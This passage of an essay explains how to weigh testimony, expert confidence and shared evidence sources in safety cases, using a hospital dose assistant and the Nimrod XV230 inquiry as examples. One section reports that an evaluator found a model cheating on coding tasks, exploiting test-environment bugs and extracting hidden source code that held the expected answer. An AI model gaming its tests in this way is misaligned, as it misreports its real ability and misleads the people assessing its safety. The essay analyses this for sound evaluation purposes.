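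The evaluator's 0.3 chance of passing an unsafe system matters much more than her 0.9 chance of passing a safe one. If she passed every safe system, the ratio would rise only to 3.3 and the hospital's confidence to 77 per cent. If she instead passed only 3 in 100 unsafe systems, the ratio would be 30 and the confidence 97 per cent. The hospital should therefore ask how often she has passed an unsafe system, which a test with planted faults measures.

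The table shows how the ratio changes when the hospital has more than one report, or gets a report indirectly. The hospital starts from even odds in every row.

| What the hospital receives | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Safe" from one evaluator | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 75% |
| "Safe" from two independent evaluators | 0.81 | 0.09 | 9.0 | 90% |
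| "Safe" from two, the second copying the first | 0.90 | 0.30 | 3.0 | 75% |
| "Safe" from two, the second copying half the time | 0.855 | 0.195 | 4.4 | 81% |
| "Safe" through one relay | 0.92 | 0.44 | 2.1 | 68% |
| "Safe" through two relays | 0.936 | 0.552 | 1.7 | 63% |
| At least one "safe" from five tests | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1.2 | 55% |

Two evaluators are independent if, for a given state of the assistant, an error by one doesn't make an error by the other more likely. In practice, evaluators often share some errors. In the fourth row, when the first evaluator has wrongly passed an unsafe assistant, the second also passes it 65 per cent of the time (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3) instead of 30 per cent. The hospital can measure this figure for two model judges. Its pharmacists take the dangerous answers that the first judge missed and calculate what share the second also missed. They also calculate what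 share of the safe answers passed by the first judge were passed by the second. The ratio of these two shares measures how much evidence the second verdict adds.

If five clinicians relied only on the supplier's brochure, their agreement can't support a claim more strongly than the brochure itself does.

A relay is anyone who passes a report on, such as a manager who summarises it for the board. The relay in the table is faithful 80 per cent of the time and otherwise writes "safe" regardless of what the evaluator said. The board therefore reads "safe" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 = 0.92 if the assistant is safe, and 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.44 if it isn't. This makes "safe" weaker evidence than it was at the source, but a warning that gets through is as strong as it was, because the relay never invents one. The evaluator says "unsafe" with probability 0.1 if the assistant is safe and 0.7 if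 it isn't, and the board hears it with probability 0.08 or 0.56, so the ratio is 1 to 7 in both cases.

In the last row, the supplier runs five tests, each as accurate as the evaluator, and discloses only a favourable result. Someone who believes the supplier ran only one test will think the ratio is 3, but it is about 1.2. That difference is a reason to ask a manufacturer for every test it has run, as a buyer of the Grenfell cladding could have done.

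### Sources of uncertain reliability

A reviewer seldom knows figures such as 0.9 and 0.3. The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), derive them from two simpler quantities. With probability r, the source is reliable and reports the truth. Otherwise her report has nothing to do with the truth, and she supports the claim with probability a. This gives:

probability of "safe" if safe = r + (1 − r)a

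probability of "safe" if unsafe = (1 − r)a

With r = 0.6 and a = 0.75, these give the evaluator's 0.9 and 0.3. If she had a strong bias towards approval, with a at 1, the ratio would fall from 3 to 2.5, and further reassurances from her would add nothing. Her "safe" would be stronger evidence if she were inclined to object, with a ratio of 7 when a is 0.25.

Asking the same source again adds less confidence than asking another source. If the evaluator runs a second test and again says "safe", the hospital's confidence rises only from 75 to 79 per cent, even if an unreliable evaluator would give each answer at random. This is because both reports depend on whether the same person is reliable. A "safe" report from a separate evaluator with the same r and a would have raised it to 90 per cent.

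A report should also change the hospital's opinion of the source. Suppose the hospital is 90 per cent confident that the assistant is safe when the evaluator says it is unsafe. Because her report is surprising, the probability that she is reliable falls from 60 to about 38 per cent. But confidence in the assistant's safety also falls, from 90 to 56 per cent. A manager who ignores her report because she is probably wrong overlooks this second change.

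*The Appeal to Expert Opinion* (Adam Harris, Ulrike Hahn and colleagues, 2016) presents a model of this kind, based on Walton's scheme, that separates expertise from trustworthiness. In two experiments, people's ratings of how convincing they found appeals to expert opinion broadly matched the model's predictions. This suggests that people treat the two qualities roughly as the model does, but not that they estimate either of them correctly.

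Each critical question corresponds to a quantity in these calculations:

| Critical question | What it helps the reviewer estimate |
|---|---|
| Expertise | r, the chance that the source's report follows the truth |
| Field | Whether a value of r from earlier cases applies to this one |
| Position to know | r again, which is 0 for a source with neither access nor other evidence |
| Trustworthiness | a, the tendency to say "safe" whatever the truth, as well as r |
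| Opinion | How faithfully the relays passed on the source's words |
| Consistency | What other sources say, and how far they share this one's errors |
| Backup evidence | The strength of the underlying evidence, and whether other sources used it too |
| "What else do you know?" | How many unfavourable results the source has left out |

The model does not include Walton's presumption that experts are reliable, so the reviewer has to choose a value for r. If she can say only that r is between 0.3 and 0.9, and a is 0.75, the hospital's confidence after one report is between 61 and 93 per cent. She should print that range so the hospital can see how much it would gain from checking the source's record.

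### From an expert's confidence to a chance of failure

Safety is usually a matter of degree. An expert might say she is 95 per cent confident that a system fails at most twice in 10,000 uses. In *Confidence*, Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007) ask what that statement implies about the chance of failure on the next use.

Suppose the expert is 1 − x confident that the failure probability is at most y, and will say nothing more. Many distributions of belief fit her statement. In the worst one, all the probability below the limit sits exactly at y, and all her doubt sits at 1, meaning that the system fails every time. The chance of failure on the next use is then:

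(1 − x) × y + x × 1 = x + y − xy

If the hospital's panel is 95 per cent confident that at most 2 doses in 10,000 will reach a patient and be dangerous, then x is 0.05 and y is 0.0002. The bound is about 0.0502, or roughly one dose in 20. Nearly all of it comes from the panel's 5 per cent doubt.

Engineers sometimes argue for a stronger claim than they need, to leave a margin for doubt. Suppose they need a failure probability of 1 in 1,000 and argue for 1 in 10,000. By this bound, their permitted doubt is x = (0.001 − 0.0001) / (1 − 0.0001), or about 0.0009, so they must be 99.91 per cent confident in the stronger claim. If they need 1 in 100,000, they must be more than 99.999 per cent confident in a claim stronger than that. Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that experts would express such confidence, or that anyone would believe them if they did.

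The bound is so severe because it assumes that if the expert is wrong, the system always fails. If the engineers could be sure that she was wrong by no more than a factor of 100, about 91 per cent confidence would be enough. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that such assumptions are possible but consider them harder to defend. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, give a more general formula:

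overall risk = P(argument correct) × risk if correct + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong

If the hospital could show that the assistant would give at most 1 dangerous dose in 100 even if the panel were wrong, the overall risk would be 0.95 × 0.0002 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 7 in 10,000. That is far below one in 20 but still above the hospital's limit of 5 in 10,000.

Less pessimistic assumptions also raise the estimated risk. Bloomfield and colleagues consider an expert who thinks the most likely failure rate is 3 in 1,000 uses, which is within level 2 of IEC 61508 (between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100), but who gives some probability to much higher rates. If she is only 67 per cent confident that the system meets level 2, her average failure probability is about 1 in 100, on the boundary with the weaker level 1. In an experiment with 12 experts, three gave the system a very high failure rate. The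 other nine were together about 90 per cent confident of level 2 or better, yet their average was also about 1 in 100. Where a safety argument depends mainly on expert judgment and compliance with procedures, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend discounting the claim heavily, for example by two levels, which is a factor of 100.

Testing can remove much of the doubt instead. Suppose the hospital runs a trial on 300 representative doses and no dangerous dose reaches a patient. This rules out an assistant that always fails. The panel's doubt now adds the most risk if the assistant's failure probability is about 1 in 280, which is high enough to matter but low enough that the assistant would fairly often complete 300 doses without a failure. If each dose carries the same independent chance of failure, the worst-case risk on the next dose falls from 1 in 20 to about 2.6 in 10,000, well within the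 hospital's limit.

Three hundred successes alone couldn't support a figure this low, so the result still depends on the panel. If the panel deserved only 50 per cent confidence, the worst-case risk after the same trial would be about 11 in 10,000. To stay within the hospital's limit, the panel must deserve at least about 79 per cent confidence with the trial, or 99.97 per cent without it. Most experts did badly on Cooke's seed questions, so the hospital should run the trial.

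Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues think expert judgment will inevitably keep an important role in safety cases, because much of the uncertainty comes from gaps in our knowledge (*Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*).

### Two-legged arguments

Engineers often support a claim with two separate arguments, or legs, such as one based on testing and one on mathematical verification, hoping that one will hold if the other has a hidden flaw. British standards for defence and air traffic software encouraged this around 2000. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, the reasoning behind the practice was informal and gave no guidance on how much confidence a second leg adds.

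Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multilegged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, calculated how adding a second argument, or leg, changes confidence in a claim about an idealised safety system. In one plausible example, the second leg reduced the doubt left by the first by two thirds. But they also found that an entirely supportive second leg can leave less confidence than the first leg alone. They take no position on whether this happens when real experts judge real systems.

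A simple example shows how it could. Two evaluators mark the assistant's answers against the same dosing guide. There is a 10 per cent chance that the guide is so lenient that any assistant would get a clean report. If the guide is sound, the marking is strict, so a safe assistant gets a clean report half the time and an unsafe one gets it one time in 100. From even odds, the hospital's confidence changes as follows:

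| Clean reports | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Ratio | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55 | 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 = 0.109 | 5.0 | 83% |
| Two | 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.1 = 0.325 | 0.9 × 0.0001 + 0.1 = 0.100 | 3.2 | 76% |
| Three | 0.9 × 0.125 + 0.1 = 0.2125 | 0.100 | 2.1 | 68% |

Either clean report alone would give 83 per cent confidence that the assistant is safe, but both together give 76 per cent because the evaluators used the same guide. Under a sound guide, even a safe assistant would often fail to get two clean reports, so the second one makes it more likely that the guide is lenient. If the evaluators had used different guides, each with an independent 10 per cent chance of being lenient, two clean reports would give 96 per cent. The hospital should therefore find out what its evaluators have in common before it pays for another report.

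Bloomfield and Rushby calculate the combined effect of diverse legs by multiplying the doubt each one leaves. If testing gives 95 per cent confidence and an independent analysis of the program gives 90 per cent, the remaining doubt is 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.5 per cent, so confidence is 99.5 per cent. They also show that the result depends on the legs being independent. Two legs of 49 per cent each give 74 per cent if they are independent, but confidence could be anywhere from 49 per cent, if they address the same concerns, to 98 per cent, if they address entirely different ones.

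They would then multiply the result by the assessor's confidence that the legs really are diverse. If that is 90 per cent, the 99.5 per cent falls to about 89.5, which is less than testing gave alone. This seems too harsh, because even if the legs overlap completely, the hospital still has the 95 per cent from testing under Bloomfield and Rushby's rule for overlapping legs. Averaging the two possibilities gives about 99 per cent (0.9 × 99.5 + 0.1 × 95).

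Multiplying doubts can also overstate confidence. Suppose the hospital was 90 per cent confident before it saw either leg. Testing has a likelihood ratio of about 2.1 and would raise this to 95 per cent, while the analysis has a ratio of 1.5 and would raise it to 93. If the two are independent, Bayes' theorem gives a combined confidence of about 96.6 per cent. Multiplying the doubts gives over 99.6 per cent, because both figures include the hospital's original confidence and multiplying them counts it twice. Bloomfield and Rushby tell assessors to check how well each evidence item distinguishes a true claim from a false one before they calculate. Assessors should keep the likelihood ratios from that check and combine them directly.

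### Confidence in a whole safety case

Researchers have proposed various methods for calculating confidence in the top claim of a safety case. Graydon and Holloway (2016; journal version 2017) examined 12 of them for NASA in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. They reproduced the inventors' examples where they could, changed them slightly, and checked whether the results still made sense. For nine of the methods, they found a case with an implausible result. Of the other three, two had no example they could reproduce, and one had an example they couldn't usefully alter.

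Some methods let good evidence hide bad evidence. In one example, a system has 21 hazards and the analyst rates the evidence for all of them favourably. When Graydon and Holloway changed one rating to 90 per cent inadequate, the overall rating fell only from 0.80 to 0.77. When they then counted 19 of the well-controlled hazards as one, without changing the system or the evidence, the overall rating fell to 0.08.

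In another method, one question the analyst answers is whether there is information on the competence of the staff who wrote a hazard log. Graydon and Holloway imagine two engineers known to be hopelessly incompetent. There is plenty of information on their competence, so an analyst who answers that question literally can conclude with very high confidence that their log is trustworthy. In a third method, when confidence that the hazard list was complete fell from 99.9 to 0.1 per cent, confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90 to 86 per cent.

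The inventors had little evidence that their methods were accurate. One team ran an experiment with 31 master's students, but used it both to set the method's parameters and to test the method. Another showed its method to 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that it would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway also found that nobody had identified a trustworthy source for the numbers these methods need. This objection also applies to the evaluator's 0.9 and 0.3, unless the hospital has measured them.

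Bloomfield and Rushby defend Assurance 2.0, their method for building and checking safety cases. Its users look for defeaters and check that the argument is logically sound before they calculate confidence. An assessor would therefore reject a claim with strong evidence against it before averaging could hide that evidence. This is a good answer to the 21 hazards, but the most important decision, which claims to accept as true, still depends on the assessor's judgment.

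They are less convincing on the grouping of hazards, where they mainly call Graydon and Holloway's examples contrived. Their own formula provides a better answer because it weights each hazard by its share of the total risk. Splitting a hazard into ten parts also splits its weight, so the result stays the same if confidence in each part equals confidence in the original hazard. The counterexample works against methods that give every hazard equal weight.

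In the earlier version of Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and Rushby multiplied the confidence in every claim or, more cautiously, added up the doubts. They no longer recommend either method for general use, because both lower confidence with every added claim, whatever the structure of the argument. Barrett and colleagues had applied both methods to part of a safety case against cyber misuse. The claim was that a developer would detect a new type of AI-enabled attack and take its AI system offline within seven days. Reaching 95 per cent confidence in this claim required about 99.3 per cent confidence in each of seven components. When the components were given illustrative confidence values between 60 and 90 per cent, multiplication gave 17 per cent confidence in the claim, and adding the doubts gave zero.

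For this example, Bloomfield and Rushby still consider multiplication correct, since the developer must detect the attack, revise the safety case and shut the system down, all in time. But Barrett and colleagues note that the steps may share a budget and a team, and so may succeed or fail together. Shared causes make two witnesses' agreement weaker evidence, but they can raise the chance that every step in a series succeeds. If each of the seven components has a 95 per cent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is 70 per cent if they are independent, and as high as 95 per cent if they always fail together. However the components depend on each other, it is at least 65 per cent.

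Barrett and colleagues also wanted a reproducible way to produce the input numbers. They gave 50 copies of the language model GPT-4o-mini expert roles, such as economist or policy analyst, and had them revise their forecasts over up to five rounds. The researchers report that on 100 already settled questions, the copies got a better calibration score than human forecasters on Metaculus, partly because the copies gave less extreme probabilities. But vague forecasts can be well calibrated, so this is weak evidence of knowledge. The copies also share their training, so they are closer to one source asked 50 times than to 50 sources, and repeating the procedure could reproduce the same mistake.

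Subjective logic, a method that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed, makes it easier to see how little evidence a source has. Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, apply it to every element of a safety argument. They divide an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. With r favourable observations, s unfavourable ones and a constant W, usually 2:

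belief = r / (r + s + W), disbelief = s / (r + s + W), uncertainty = W / (r + s + W)

The chief pharmacist's records, with 131 dangerous prescriptions stopped and 9 missed, give a belief of 0.92, a disbelief of 0.06 and an uncertainty of 0.01. Records from a ward that had stopped three out of three would give a belief of 0.6, no disbelief and an uncertainty of 0.4. Separating uncertainty from disbelief is useful for testimony, because an empty assurance from a supplier should leave the hospital uncertain rather than convinced that the model is dangerous.

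Herd and colleagues also attach numbers to Toulmin's warrant. For each link in the argument, an assessor states how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise is true and how strongly if it is false. In their example, belief given a true premise is 0.95 for each link, so belief in the top claim is only 0.86 even with perfect evidence at the bottom. They set belief given a false premise to complete disbelief, so a false premise makes the conclusion false. This assumption is too strict for most testimony, since the assistant may be safe even if the supplier's statement about it is false.

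Herd and colleagues combine opinions from independent sources in a way that reduces uncertainty, and average the opinions of dependent ones. Averaging suits an evaluator who copies another, but two model judges that share only some of their errors fall between the independent and dependent cases. They acknowledge that real evidence is often not independent, for instance when several measurements come from the same dataset, and leave a systematic treatment to future work.

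*How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (Diemert, Shortt and Weber, 2024) reports, according to Bloomfield and Rushby, that practitioners doubt whether nuanced assessments can be "reduced to a number" and whether the results are trustworthy. Better formulas are unlikely to resolve these doubts. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people get similar results from the same argument, whether equally good arguments for one system get similar scores, and whether low scores go with more accidents. Accidents are too rare to answer the last question quickly, but safety cases with planted faults could provide a quick answer. If assessors using a method don't assign lower confidence to the faulty versions, there is no reason to use it.

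## Finding the testimony behind an evidence item

A reviewer can calculate the weight of testimony only if she knows it is there. The hospital's diagram at least mentions a panel, a supplier and an evaluator, but in many safety cases the evidence item is a proof, a table of test results or a failure rate that mentions no one.

### Tests and proofs

In *Argument Schemes in Computer System Safety Engineering*, Yuan and Kelly (2011) proposed ten argumentation schemes for safety cases, with critical questions for each. Their schemes include arguments from hazard analysis, historical data, testing, backup components and formal verification (a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). They use Walton's argument from expert opinion to explain what a scheme is, but none of their own ten is an appeal to expertise.

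Expertise returns when someone challenges the argument. For five of the ten schemes, the reply that Yuan and Kelly suggest depends at least partly on somebody's experience:

| Scheme | Challenge | Suggested reply |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard avoidance | Is the list of hazards complete and accurate? | The engineers' experience, and standard techniques |
| Functional decomposition | Is the list of safety-related functions complete? | The experience of whoever made the list, and standard techniques |
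| Formal verification | Did the analysts do the proof properly? | The analysts' experience |
| Verification testing (against the specification) | Did the testers do the tests properly? | The testers' experience, and good tools and methods |
| Validation testing (in conditions of use) | Did the testers do the tests properly? | The testers' experience |

One of their examples is an insulin pump that never exceeded its maximum dose in 400 tests. If a reader asks whether the testers did the tests properly, and the author replies that the testers are experienced, the argument becomes an argument from expert opinion. All six of Walton's questions then apply to the testers, but the diagram still contains only a circle for the test results.

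The reply is also weaker than it needs to be. Experienced testers probably know how to run a test, but their experience doesn't show what they did on this occasion. For example, the supervisor of Sapa's main laboratory led the falsification there. Someone who watched the pump tests could supply an argument from position to know, and a second team could rerun some of them. A separate program can often check every step of a proof.

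Even with a perfect proof that software meets its specification, someone must still judge whether the specification describes safe behaviour. Yuan and Kelly give the example of an Airbus A320 that landed at Warsaw in a thunderstorm in 1993. Because braking in the air is dangerous, its designers had specified that the braking system should work only once both main wheels were on the ground. The aircraft tilted in a crosswind and landed on one wheel, the brakes did nothing for about nine seconds, and it ran off the runway. A proof that the software met this specification would have been correct, but it would not have revealed the flaw in the specification. Somebody had judged the specification to be complete, and a reviewer who read only the proof would not have learned who.

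### A judgment inside a measurement

In June 2026, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR 2026). METR tried to measure the model's 50 per cent time horizon, which is the time a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains that METR used over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day. The result is a number of hours, which looks like an instrument reading.

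METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to score the runs in which the model cheated:

| How METR treats cheating | Time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
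|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

The model did the same things in all three rows, yet the highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR also had to judge which runs involved cheating, and could rescore only the runs where it had noticed cheating.

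None of the three rules is clearly right. A model that steals the answer might still have been able to do the task, so counting the run as a failure may understate its ability. Discarding the runs left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting the runs as successes produced a figure far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

A developer could cite "time horizon: 11.3 hours" to argue that a model like this one can't automate AI research. That figure comes from the scoring rule most favourable to the developer's claim, but a reader of the safety case would have no way to tell. METR does not rely on the figure, and it calls none of the three figures robust. It concludes that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, but bases this on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI shared with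 it. The outside evaluator's conclusion therefore depends partly on the developer's testimony.

METR discloses all this, and adds that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post. It says it changed no conclusions because of their review, but that the public should not treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An author who copies only one number into a safety case omits these warnings. A reviewer who finds such a number should ask who decided which runs to count, and what the result would have been under the other rules.

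### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006 an RAF reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air. The crew could not reach the burning compartment, which had no automatic fire suppression, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led an independent inquiry and published *The Nimrod Review* (2009).

The manufacturer (BAE Systems) and a project team at the Ministry of Defence wrote the aircraft's safety case between 2001 and 2005, with the defence technology company QinetiQ as independent adviser. One hazard in the safety case, H73, was a fire caused by a duct that carried very hot air through a compartment where fuel could collect.

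The danger from H73 depended partly on how often fuel leaked. The safety case gave the probability of a leak as between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a million and rated it "Improbable". The argument was that leaks had been this rare in service and would therefore stay this rare. Yuan and Kelly used this example as the basis of their scheme for arguments from historical data. Citing the review, they point out that the incident database might not have captured all minor leaks. They also report that maintenance staff thought leaks from fuel couplings were far more frequent than suggested by the generic data, which came from the MRA4, the aircraft's planned replacement.

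The people who repaired the leaks were in the best position to know how common they were, but they had no part in preparing the safety case. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told a nuclear industry conference that nobody at RAF Kinloss, the fleet's base, had helped to write it. Very few people at the base knew it existed.

The review's executive summary, which a training firm republished as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes what happened next. BAE had left 40 per cent of the hazards "Open" and 30 per cent "Unclassified", and H73 was among them. At handover meetings in 2004, BAE gave its customer the impression that it had finished the work, and deliberately did not disclose how much was outstanding. The ministry's team had put a relatively junior person in charge without adequate supervision. The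 team did not read BAE's reports carefully, but signed off the work and later classified the risk from H73 as "Tolerable". QinetiQ also signed off the work, although its staff had read none of BAE's reports.

The ministry's team and QinetiQ had relied on BAE's account of its own work, so their signatures added almost nothing to that account. A reader of the finished safety case might still have counted three organisations vouching for it.

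Each of these failures corresponds to a critical question that somebody could have asked:

| What went wrong | Question that nobody pressed |
|---|---|
| The incident database might have missed minor leaks. | Position to know: would this source have recorded most leaks? |
| The leak figures came from generic data for another version of the aircraft. | Field: do the data cover this aircraft? |
| Maintenance staff believed leaks were far more common. | Consistency: what do other knowledgeable people say? |
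| BAE concealed how many hazards it had left open. | Trustworthiness, and "What else do you know?" |
| The ministry's team did not read the reports carefully. | Opinion: what did BAE actually write about H73? |
| A junior person managed the project without adequate supervision. | Expertise: how well could this person judge BAE's work? |
| QinetiQ approved reports that its staff had not read. | Backup evidence: what did QinetiQ base its approval on? |

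The opinion question would have been the easiest to answer, because anyone who looked up H73 in BAE's work could have found that BAE had not finished assessing it.

Haddon-Cave blames the lack of curiosity on a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was less relevant than it seemed, because much of it predated the permanent air-to-air refuelling equipment that British Aerospace fitted in about 1989. The rupture of a hot-air duct on another Nimrod in November 2004 had also been a warning.

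It is harder to say whether a realistic leak rate would have saved XV230. Haddon-Cave concluded that the fuel most likely overflowed during refuelling and that a leaking coupling was the second most likely source, so better leak figures might not have led anyone to the overflow. But Army Technology reports that Baber, the leader of the ministry's team, said the explosion should have had a higher rating than "improbable", which would have warranted further action. If engineers had then dealt with the hot duct, they would have removed the ignition source however the fuel escaped.

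### What reviewers usually check

Nimrod is now a standard lesson for people who review safety cases. ONR, the British nuclear regulator, gives its inspectors a guide with an appendix on the shortcomings that Haddon-Cave found. To learn how people in several industries gain confidence in a safety case, Diemert and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners who had worked on real ones. Of the 19:

- all used some form of review by colleagues or independent reviewers
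- 12 had looked for defeaters
- nine had used checklists
- two had used a numerical method on a real system, and 13 had a negative opinion of such methods

Participants used "review" to describe very different amounts of work. Only five described checking step by step whether an argument's premises supported each conclusion. They contrasted this with reviews that check spelling, notation or style. One participant felt that people rely too much on peer review.

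Another participant's organisation had written a safety case for every release of its product. When its staff first looked deliberately for reasons to doubt one, they found about 25 problems they had missed, about 12 of them hard to fix. This is one person's recollection, but it suggests that ordinary review can miss many problems.

A reviewer could use any of these methods without asking where a piece of evidence came from. She might confirm that a test report supports the claim above it, and tick "test report" on her checklist, without finding out who ran the test. Someone looking for defeaters would find a problem with the source only if she happened to consider it.

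The interviews can't show how common this is, because Diemert and colleagues recruited people from their own professional networks, mostly in North America, and asked about confidence in general rather than about sources. They mention a study in which Törner and Öhman interviewed ten engineers at three Swedish car companies in 2008. Some of the engineers worried that suppliers might protect their intellectual property by withholding technical details needed for a safety case. When a supplier does this, whoever writes the safety case usually has little to cite except the supplier's word.

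### Five questions for each evidence item

A reviewer can look for testimony directly by asking five questions about every evidence item.

1. **Who asserts it?** The answer should be a person or a team, not a document. If nobody's name is on the item, the reviewer can ask who would have to explain it if it proved wrong. For a model's verdict, she needs the model's version and the name of whoever wrote its instructions.
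2. **What did they see themselves?** A tester may have watched every run or only read the summary. The reviewer should separate what the source observed from what the source concluded.
3. **What did they take from others?** This includes data, definitions, answer keys, software and assumptions. For anything important on this list, the reviewer goes back to the first question and asks who asserts it. She thereby uncovers the testimony chain, the series of people, documents or models through which the assertion passed. Each link can weaken it.
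4. **Who else depends on the same source?** The reviewer compares her notes on all the items and looks for names and documents that occur more than once.
5. **What check stands outside the chain?** A useful check is one that could come out badly even if everyone in the chain sincerely believed the claim. Asking the Nimrod maintenance staff about leaks would have been such a check, but QinetiQ's signature was not.

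The fourth question goes further than the usual advice on independence. Yuan and Kelly, drawing on earlier work, distinguish conceptual from mechanistic independence. Testing a program and analysing its code without running it are conceptually independent because they rest on different theories. A human code review and an automated one are only mechanistically independent because they apply the same theory in different ways. Yuan and Kelly consider conceptual independence more important, but warn that even diverse evidence can rest on the same incorrect data. For example, a tester and an analyst who use different methods may both be working from the same faulty specification, written by one engineer.

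### Tracing the dose assistant's evidence

Suppose one of the hospital's pharmacists, who had no part in writing the safety case, spends two days telephoning the people behind its four evidence items. She might fill in the following table:

| | Panel's estimate | Supplier's statement | Evaluator's report | Second model's scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who asserts it? | Five clinicians, and the analyst who combined their numbers | The supplier's head of sales, who signed it | The evaluator's test lead and two pharmacists | The second model, and the hospital engineer who wrote its instructions |
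| What did they see themselves? | One afternoon of the assistant's suggestions on adult wards | Nothing: she has never opened the test log | 1,000 of the assistant's answers | The model processed 10,000 answers. The engineer read about 20. |
| What did they take from others? | The supplier's datasheet ("more than 99% safe") | The datasheet, and an assurance from the engineers | An answer key of correct doses, from the supplier | The same answer key, which the engineer pasted into the instructions |
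| Who else depends on the same source? | The head of sales, who used the datasheet | The panel, which read the datasheet | The second model, which used the key | The evaluator's pharmacists, who used the key |
| What check stands outside the chain? | Count the dangerous answers in a random sample | Put the hospital's own questions to the model, including many on kidney failure | Have hospital pharmacists re-mark 50 answers without the key | Have hospital pharmacists mark a sample of the answers that the model passed, without the key |

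The most important discovery is that the evaluator's report and the second model's scores both rely on the same answer key. They looked like separate evidence because one came from human pharmacists at an outside body and the other from a machine at the hospital. Suppose the key gives the normal adult dose of a drug that the kidneys remove from the body, but omits the reduction for patients with kidney failure. The evaluator's pharmacists, whose contract requires them to mark against the key, would pass the full dose, and so would the second model. Until somebody checks the key, the hospital should count the two items as one when it asks whether the doses are right. The second model's 10,000 scores reduce the effect of chance, but they can't correct a mistake in the key.

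The hospital's pharmacists can check the answer key by working out the doses from a national formulary, a standard reference book on medicines, before they look at the supplier's answers. A random sample of 100 entries could easily miss a few mistakes, so they should also check every entry on kidney failure, where a mistake would do the most harm. If the key is sound, the evaluator's report and the model's scores count as two separate items of evidence again, except where they depend on something else in common.

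The panel's evidence also overlaps with the supplier's, but less completely. The clinicians watched the assistant for an afternoon, so their estimate rests partly on their own observations, though the datasheet figure may have influenced it. The supplier's statement is the weakest because the person who signed it was not in a position to know whether the testing was adequate. The hospital should go to the engineers who ran the tests.

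All four items depend partly on the supplier. To help with all of them, the hospital's pharmacists could mark a random sample of the assistant's answers using only the formulary. The hospital should probably do this before it spends money on anything else in the bottom row.

The hospital can then rewrite its diagram so that a reader sees the testimony. The original entry for the evaluator was:

- Goal G4: The outside evaluator reports few dangerous answers. Solution Sn3: evaluation report.

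Suppose the evaluator's pharmacists found 4 dangerous answers in 1,000. A fuller version would be:

- Goal G4: Fewer than 1 in 100 of the assistant's answers on adult doses are dangerous.
  - Strategy S2: Argument from the judgment of the evaluator's two pharmacists, who marked 1,000 answers and found 4 dangerous. Solution Sn3: evaluation report.
    - Goal G6: The answers came from the version that the hospital uses. Source: the test lead, who ran the tests. Solution Sn5: test log with version numbers.
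    - Goal G7: The two pharmacists can recognise a dangerous dose. Source: the evaluator. Solution Sn6: their marks on 50 answers with planted errors.
    - Goal G8: The answer key is correct. Source: the supplier, which wrote it. No outside check yet.
    - Goal G9: The report covers every test that the evaluator ran. Source: the evaluator's director. Solution Sn7: signed statement, and a contract under which the supplier can't block publication.

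G4 is now a claim about the assistant rather than about a report. Finding four dangerous answers in a sample of 1,000 supports it with a little over 95 per cent confidence, provided the sample was random and G6 to G9 are true. G8 has no solution beneath it. In GSN, a hollow diamond marks a goal as undeveloped, so a reader can see the gap immediately.

Authors may not want to show such gaps. Some practitioners interviewed by Diemert and colleagues were reluctant to leave even resolved defeaters in a finished safety case, because they feared that readers unfamiliar with the technique would criticise it unduly. A hospital that writes "no outside check yet" also risks undue criticism. A regulator could reduce this risk by asking every applicant for the sources, so that a safety case doesn't look worse than its rivals just for being candid.

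### When to stop tracing

One objection is that tracing never ends. The formulary's editors relied on clinical trials, the people who ran the trials relied on laboratories, and the laboratories relied on the makers of their instruments. Practitioners already have this problem with defeaters. Those Diemert and colleagues interviewed complained that there are no clear rules for when to stop looking for them, whereas established failure analysis methods have criteria that help.

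The reviewer can decide by asking how much harm would follow if the assertion were false, and how easily someone outside the chain could check it:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Serious if false | Check it, then stop. Example: the answer key is correct. | Trace it to someone who saw the facts, and do not let the safety case depend on it alone. Example: the supplier's test questions were not in the training data. |
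| Minor if false | Name the source and stop, but check a few such assertions at random. Example: five clinicians sat on the panel. | Name the source and stop. Example: each clinician spent about an hour on her estimate. |

The reviewer can test whether an assertion is serious by striking it out, along with everything that depends on it, and checking whether the rest of the safety case still supports the main claim. If she strikes out the answer key, she also loses the evaluator's report and the second model's scores. The key is serious because the remaining evidence, a panel with one afternoon's experience and a statement by a head of sales, would not be enough to support the main claim.

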